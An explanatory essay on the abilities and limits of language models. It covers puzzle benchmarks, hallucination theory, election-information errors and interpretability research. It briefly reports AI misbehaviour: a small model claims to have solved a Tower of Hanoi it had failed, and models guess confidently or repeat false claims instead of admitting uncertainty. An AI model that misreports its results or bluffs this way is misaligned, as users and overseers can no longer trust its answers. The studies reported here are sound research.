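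| Date | Program | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander assigned the December 2024 score himself, and he had already made a scoring mistake once. In September 2022 he counted three passes and announced that he had won, but professional evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge allowed only one, because the llama's bell was unclear and the red basketball looked orange. Branwen, the judge the two had agreed on, confirmed the final result.

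The rules of the bet favoured Alexander, because a program had ten tries at each prompt and needed to pass only three of the five. If a program draws one image in ten correctly, and the images are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing a given prompt and about a 75 per cent chance of passing at least three. By June 2025 the extra tries no longer mattered, because ChatGPT got each picture right on the first try. The improvement took years instead of the months Alexander had predicted, but it did not require something close to full human intelligence, contrary to Vitor's prediction.

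In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image programs had mastered compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data. He asked the same program for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The program failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

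Memorised prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Marcus also reports that ChatGPT correctly drew a nightclub where a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and nobody had been publishing that prompt for three years. Each error on the stage replaced an unusual feature with a more usual one, since people nearly always have two arms and bicycles nearly always have wheels. ChatGPT had become good at combining ordinary things in new ways but was still poor at drawing things that depart from their normal form.

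Alexander also found a limit when he asked ChatGPT for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline in its hands, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. ChatGPT got some of the details wrong. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted he could not prove it.

Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In July 2025 he wrote that he had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen that a teenager would notice. The forecast has a year left. As with his earlier offer, he specified no failure rate, so he could be proved right even if a program drew everything perfectly except for persistent mistakes with unusual numbers of legs.

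### Familiar problems with altered details

A better way to tell whether a model has a skill or has only memorised examples is to change a familiar problem so that the memorised answer is wrong but the same skill still solves it. A model that had only memorised would fail every altered problem, while one with the full skill would do as well as before. In tests from 2023 and 2024, language models usually scored somewhere between these two results.

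*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4 and other models on unfamiliar versions of eleven tasks. One was adding numbers in base 9, where 27 plus 62 is 100 instead of 89 because each column carries at nine instead of ten. The method is otherwise the same, but nearly all the sums in a model's training text are in base 10. The models did consistently worse on the unfamiliar versions, though they often did much better than guessing.

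*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested models on school arithmetic. The researchers turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and filled each in 50 ways with new names and numbers. Scores generally fell, particularly when the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Schoolchildren might do the same, since every number in an exercise usually has a purpose, but the error still shows that the models relied on how such exercises normally look.

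In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. The following year the team tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words, but it still did better when the answer was likely text.

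Lukas Berglund and colleagues described an odder failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name her son. To check that this wasn't just because the second fact was rarer on the web, the researchers trained models on invented facts stated in only one order. When asked in the other order, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. They could answer in that order when the fact was in the prompt. The problem was therefore in how training stores facts, not in how models reason about them, and a model that can search for a name and read the page can avoid it.

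### Apple's puzzles

The next Apple experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a temporary place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

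The team ran reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. According to Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, it succeeded less than 80 per cent of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight.

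Shojaee and colleagues also reported that the models began to write shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put the full solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Following a method should be easier than finding one, so this second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models merely hadn't thought of the method.

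Objections came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Apple had tested such cases and marked the models wrong. This was a mistake, and Apple's team later restricted the analysis to smaller numbers of pairs, but also noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

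Lawsen also argued that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles, and Apple removed those with more than 12 disks, but the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen answered that models sometimes cut long lists short on purpose, and he cited an output that ended "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came 40 to 50 moves into a solution of 255.

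For his third objection, he asked for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Several models wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. Still, someone who can write a program for any number of disks seems to have grasped the rule better than someone who can list 255 moves. But this program is in many textbooks, so the models may have recalled it. A puzzle that nobody had published a program for would be a much better test.

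In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep long answers from causing failures, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the position reached. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they struggled from four disks on, often moving the same disks back and forth legally.

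The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody leaves their agent. Repeating this 98 times leaves two pairs for a last trip, for a total of 197 crossings. With three seats there is no such routine, so the solver has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

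### Small errors in long tasks

The Tower of Hanoi does have a routine, so its failure needs another explanation. One candidate is the arithmetic that made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, because a solution counts only if every move is right. If errors are independent and equally likely on every move, the permitted error rate shrinks quickly as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves needed | Error rate that gives an even chance of a perfect solution |
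|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 45 |
| 7 | 127 | 1 in 184 |
| 8 | 255 | 1 in 368 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,476 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.5 million |

A constant error rate per move cannot fully explain Claude's failures. Eight disks need about twice as many moves as seven, so at a constant rate, a model that solved 80 per cent of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64 per cent of eight-disk ones. Claude solved almost none, so its errors must have become more frequent in the larger puzzle. When Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness in picking tokens was not the cause either.

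*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a related explanation that fits better. Its experiment labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 6 is 110, and its last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The model only had to apply this rule, but its accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The results fitted a formula in which many small random errors accumulate. Errors that add up until they change a move could produce a steeper drop than independent mistakes would. On this account, the models failed because they could not carry out a known procedure accurately for long enough, not because they could not reason about the puzzle.

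If accuracy is the problem, checking should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate call of a language model and took a vote among repeated answers. If one answer in 100 is wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about three times in 10,000. The same kind of model that goes wrong within 50 moves can therefore finish a million if other software tracks the position and counts the votes.

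Marcus acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens these puzzles as evidence against language models. He answered that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that calculators weren't invented to make human mistakes. That is a sensible requirement for a machine that will run a power grid, but it differs from the standard in his essay on GPT-2. There he treated failures as evidence of a lack of understanding, whereas a person who gives up on the 60th move of a disk puzzle usually understands the rules.

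### Newer failures, and some that disappeared

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) again reported limits that set in as puzzles grew larger under fixed rules. *LEAD* (2026) used the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, and included the best strategy in the prompt, to separate errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the position after a correct move. A person moving real disks can't make the second kind of error, because the disks stay where they are put.

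Some failures are new because they occur in long chains of thought, which GPT-3 did not have. On a two-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes three moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the solution at once, then went through it at least six more times looking for ambiguities in the question. On a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, it concluded "Perfect!" after rejecting several legal moves and overlooking an illegal one.

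*Circular Reasoning* (2026) documents models that get stuck in loops. In one case, researchers asked a 32-billion-parameter model to move 18 disks so that the number of times each disk moved followed the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 2,584). This is impossible, because those numbers add up to 6,764 and moving 18 disks takes at least 262,143 moves. The model stated the formula for the minimum number of moves near the start of its reasoning, which was enough to show that there was no solution, but it tried to find the moves anyway.

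Small models can also report success when they have failed. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, made an illegal move at step 23, continued, and reported after 63 moves that every disk was in place. Seven disks require at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six. GPT-2's wrong answer about trophies was obviously wrong, but a reader would have to follow this solution move by move to find the error.

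Other well-known failures have also gone away. Language models read tokens instead of letters, which makes it hard for them to count the r's in "strawberry". People long mocked them for getting it wrong, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) mentions in passing that they can now do it. His main subject is forecasting contests, which are a better test of whether models have learned a skill. People and programs estimate the chances of events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in the training data. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such programs, had written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. But on 20 August 2026, a program was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and programs held five of the top ten places. The programs still learned how to forecast from human examples.

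### Forecasts of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI researchers also underestimated progress, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

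The forecasting errors were largest in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such results in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

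Todd thinks one of his mistakes was measuring progress in percentage points. Low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect another two points next time. People who tried a few prompts on each new model and found that most still failed could have made the same mistake.

Not every forecast was too low. Most people correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd suspects that he overestimated AI companies' revenue. The scoring also covers whole systems, whose progress Todd attributes to pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the software that lets models act as agents, so it does not show what larger text predictors would have achieved by themselves. A score of 94 per cent on hard mathematics does not settle Marcus's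 prediction either, because he needs only to find failures that are easy to produce, and a program that can prove a theorem may still draw four legs when asked for a five-legged dog.

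## Whether more fluent models are more truthful

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model with a low loss should give a high probability to "arthritis" after "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop". GPT-3 gave this false answer. A false sentence can also be likely because of its form. Obituaries usually give a date of birth, so a model that continues the obituary of someone who isn't in its training data should write a date, which will almost certainly be wrong. Researchers call a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

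### Misconceptions that larger models learned better

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often models repeat popular mistakes. Its 817 questions cover subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a false belief. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided saying anything false on 58 per cent of the questions. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question managed 94 per cent.

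Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced "You smash a mirror." The answer from a version with 6.7 billion parameters was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the answer from the full-size model was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the last answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the training text, and they argue that a model that learns its text better should produce more of them. GPT-3 also multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. It made that mistake because it had learned the text too poorly, so better prediction should make such errors rarer.

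The scoring probably exaggerates the decline, because an answer like "No comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers. The researchers had also tried 437 of the questions on the full-size GPT-3 and kept only those it did not consistently get right, which put it at a disadvantage against its smaller versions. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between ready-made answers and could not be evasive. GPT-Neo/J, a family of models not used to select the questions, showed the same trend.

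The trend did not hold everywhere. *Inverse Scaling*, a later collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, includes some on which performance recovered as the models grew further. Developers have also trained models further after pretraining so that they repeat common misconceptions less often, an approach Lin and colleagues had expected to work better than size alone. Their result is therefore evidence against the 2020 hope that a bigger GPT-3 would be enough, but not against the systems developers have built since.

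### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The early models often avoided a question by declining to answer or going off topic. The newer ones, which developers had enlarged and trained to follow instructions, rarely did. They got more answers right, but according to a summary of *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, they also gave "an apparently sensible yet wrong answer" much more often. The models could solve hard problems and still fail easy ones, so users could not find a level of difficulty at which they could trust the answers. The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they selected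 these examples, the collection doesn't show how common the failures were.

Figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, show how a chatbot can improve and become more misleading at the same time. NewsGuard tests the ten leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating in the news. They repeated the claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, as The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports. NewsGuard also counted the other responses:

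| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |

In 2024, 26 per cent of the answers the chatbots gave were wrong. If they had answered every question with that error rate, they would have repeated 26 per cent of the claims instead of 18. The drop in refusals therefore explains about half of the increase, and a higher error rate among the answers explains the rest.

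### Why a good predictor makes up birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would lead to some hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

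The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Divide all the plausible statements that a model might produce into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make a test that is half true statements from the training text and half errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the model as judging the statement valid, and otherwise as judging it invalid. The theorem relates the model's mistakes on this test to the errors it produces when it writes:

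share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance. δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering the probabilities of all these statements together would reduce the loss, training would already have done it.

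To see why the formula holds, suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all the errors. It must give each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write one of them at least a tenth of the time. Now suppose it wrongly rejects some true statements because it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold the same total probability they have in real text. The true ones can make up only a little of this total, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 is there because errors and true statements each make up only half of the test.

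A single birthday can be used to check the formula. Suppose the model has never seen the date but must answer, so there is one valid answer and 364 errors. A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the correct one, which makes up half of the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. Random guessing is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

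How often a model has to guess like this depends on how rare the facts are. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but some people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use the mathematician Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next birthday to come up will belong to somebody whose birthday the model has never read.

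The full result for such arbitrary facts is that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

share of answers that are false ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of statements in the training data and s is the share of them that are the only one about their subject. Suppose there are 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. With only a million statements the guarantee drops to 8 per cent, because the third term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated predictor that, with 100 million statements, would almost certainly be wrong no more than about 20 per cent of the time, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

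This formula does not include the number of parameters. However large a model is, it can't work out a birthday that its training text neither states nor implies. More text helps with people who are mentioned again, but it also adds people mentioned for the first time, so s need not fall. This limits what scaling can do, but only for facts that follow no pattern. A person who had read the same text would not know those birthdays either, but unlike the model, most people would admit it.

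Better models do eliminate other errors. Many language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence about a man. If the two sentences are equally common, such a model must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Any model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this mistake. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

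The proof applies to any system fitted closely to the distribution of human text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. People who blame hallucination on next-token prediction in particular are therefore mistaken.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, and describe a program that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a stored list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program predicts human text poorly, so the theorem does not apply to it. Further training can also shift a language model's predictions away from its pretraining text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

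The theory also explains little about errors like the knuckle-cracking one, since it assumes that the training text is true. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not define truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in that version is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates only if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Real training text contains many mistakes, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their bound.

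### Tests that reward guessing

Models still hallucinate even if they can be trained to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

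Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can reliably answer 60 of them. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The other guesses, getting 10 right and making 30 false statements. If the test gives one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model that guesses scores 70 and the other scores 60. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

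| Confidence required (t) | Points lost per wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

When OpenAI announced the paper in September 2025, it gave an example from SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the other 52 per cent. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison shows that a developer can remove most of the errors without making the model know more. It doesn't prove that o4-mini guessed because of test scores, since many users may also prefer a confident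 answer to none.

Web search helps in a different way, by supplying the missing fact. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o got 38 per cent of SimpleQA right from memory and 90 per cent with web search. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination, but point out that the usual grading still rewards a model for guessing when the search finds nothing. Search may not help with mistakes like miscounted letters. It also depends on the quality of the pages it finds, and the American elections of 2026 tested this on a large scale.

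### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Voters ask about deadlines and polling places, which have definite answers that change from one election to the next. Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed body of text and knows nothing after its cutoff date unless web search is on.

Expert raters judged about half of the models' answers about elections inaccurate in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a test by Proof News from early 2024. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

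The largest test in 2026 came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common voter questions about 63 close races and had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 per cent of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The errors in 5.9 per cent of the sample could have led a voter to miss a deadline, for example, or make a similar mistake. Claude was outdated or wrong in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

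Fluency does not easily explain the differences between products, since all of them write well. The differences may depend more on when each product searches and which pages it relies on. The answers in the study had about ten citations each, so a lack of sources was not the main problem. Chatbots declined or failed to answer 32 per cent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. A low error rate alone does not show that a chatbot is useful, because the chatbot may be answering fewer questions.

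Other tests gave different error rates, partly because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from cited websites that also appeared to be written with AI.

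Chatbots have also repeated a more deliberate falsehood. A firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October that it had been making up its survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the fake polls in chatbots' answers about 15 races. Better writing or a better memory would not have prevented this, because the chatbots were repeating what their sources said. The New York Times and other poll trackers had also picked up the numbers, despite their greater experience with polls.

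A chatbot with search should be compared with what people would find without a chatbot. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, one of the experts NPR consulted, said that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic".

### Fluent writing and readers' trust

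Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that readers supply the meaning of generated text themselves. Whether or not they are right, readers judge an answer's reliability by how it is written. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence.

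Checking the answers doesn't reliably solve the problem. People who reviewed answers in the *Nature* study often missed errors, and Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that users "tend to rely too much on models".

Style also largely determines whether people can tell a model from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a particular personality, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. The instructions told the model how to behave but did not make it better informed about the world, so a model can become much more convincing as a person without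 becoming more truthful.

Style can also make people more careful. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the search engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

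## What is found inside the models

A model that answers "95" to "36 + 59" may have stored the sum or worked it out, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Testing the model on altered problems gives some indication, but researchers can also look inside it. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. Researchers with access to a model can record all of these numbers. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, this does not tell them what procedure the model follows, because its parameters were set by training and not by the people who wrote the software.

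### Reading and editing a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a procedure in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The team trained a small version of GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares, such as C5 and D6, with no rules and no board. After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team left out of the training data every game that began on C5, one of the four possible openings.

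To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained a probe, a small separate program that uses the network's activations to predict whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Because a probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, the team also tried one on a network with random parameters, where it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to identify the state of the board.

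A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed from white to black. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. The team had to edit several layers in a row, because after a single edit the next layer could change the disc back.

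A simpler probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights, had been wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network records discs as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, and a simple probe can read the board when it uses those labels. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers trained it to look for the wrong categories. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

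The network recovered the board from moves alone, which counts against Bender and Koller's claim that nobody can recover a relation from one side of it. But the network has never seen a disc, and people can write down an Othello position completely.

### From memorising to a procedure

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the entire method a small network used for modular addition. In this kind of addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 113, 100 plus 20 is 7. The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too.

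The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. A circle starts again automatically, so adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum. The network then scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. One circle is not enough, though. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The network therefore used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

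The network had built this procedure before its results on new sums suddenly improved. They improved as training, which penalised large parameters, removed the memorised answers. This supports Branwen's argument that a procedure eventually takes less space than a table. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since the network had a single task and saw nearly a third of all possible cases thousands of times.

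Networks that had learned modular multiplication looked much messier, because researchers found that they used all the frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used a tool suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does, by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. If numbers wrap around at 7 and the base is 3, then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are written as powers, the network is as orderly as the one that adds.

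### Tracing a Claude model

In 2025 Anthropic traced how a much larger system, its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular answers. According to Queloz and Beckmann, almost every neuron in such a model responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with units that are rarely active and tend to stand for one concept each. They then calculate how much each unit contributes to later ones, and discard the weaker of the millions of links until they have a readable diagram. The diagram is approximate because the second network cannot reproduce all of the model's calculations.

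When Claude completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so association and inference both contributed to the answer.

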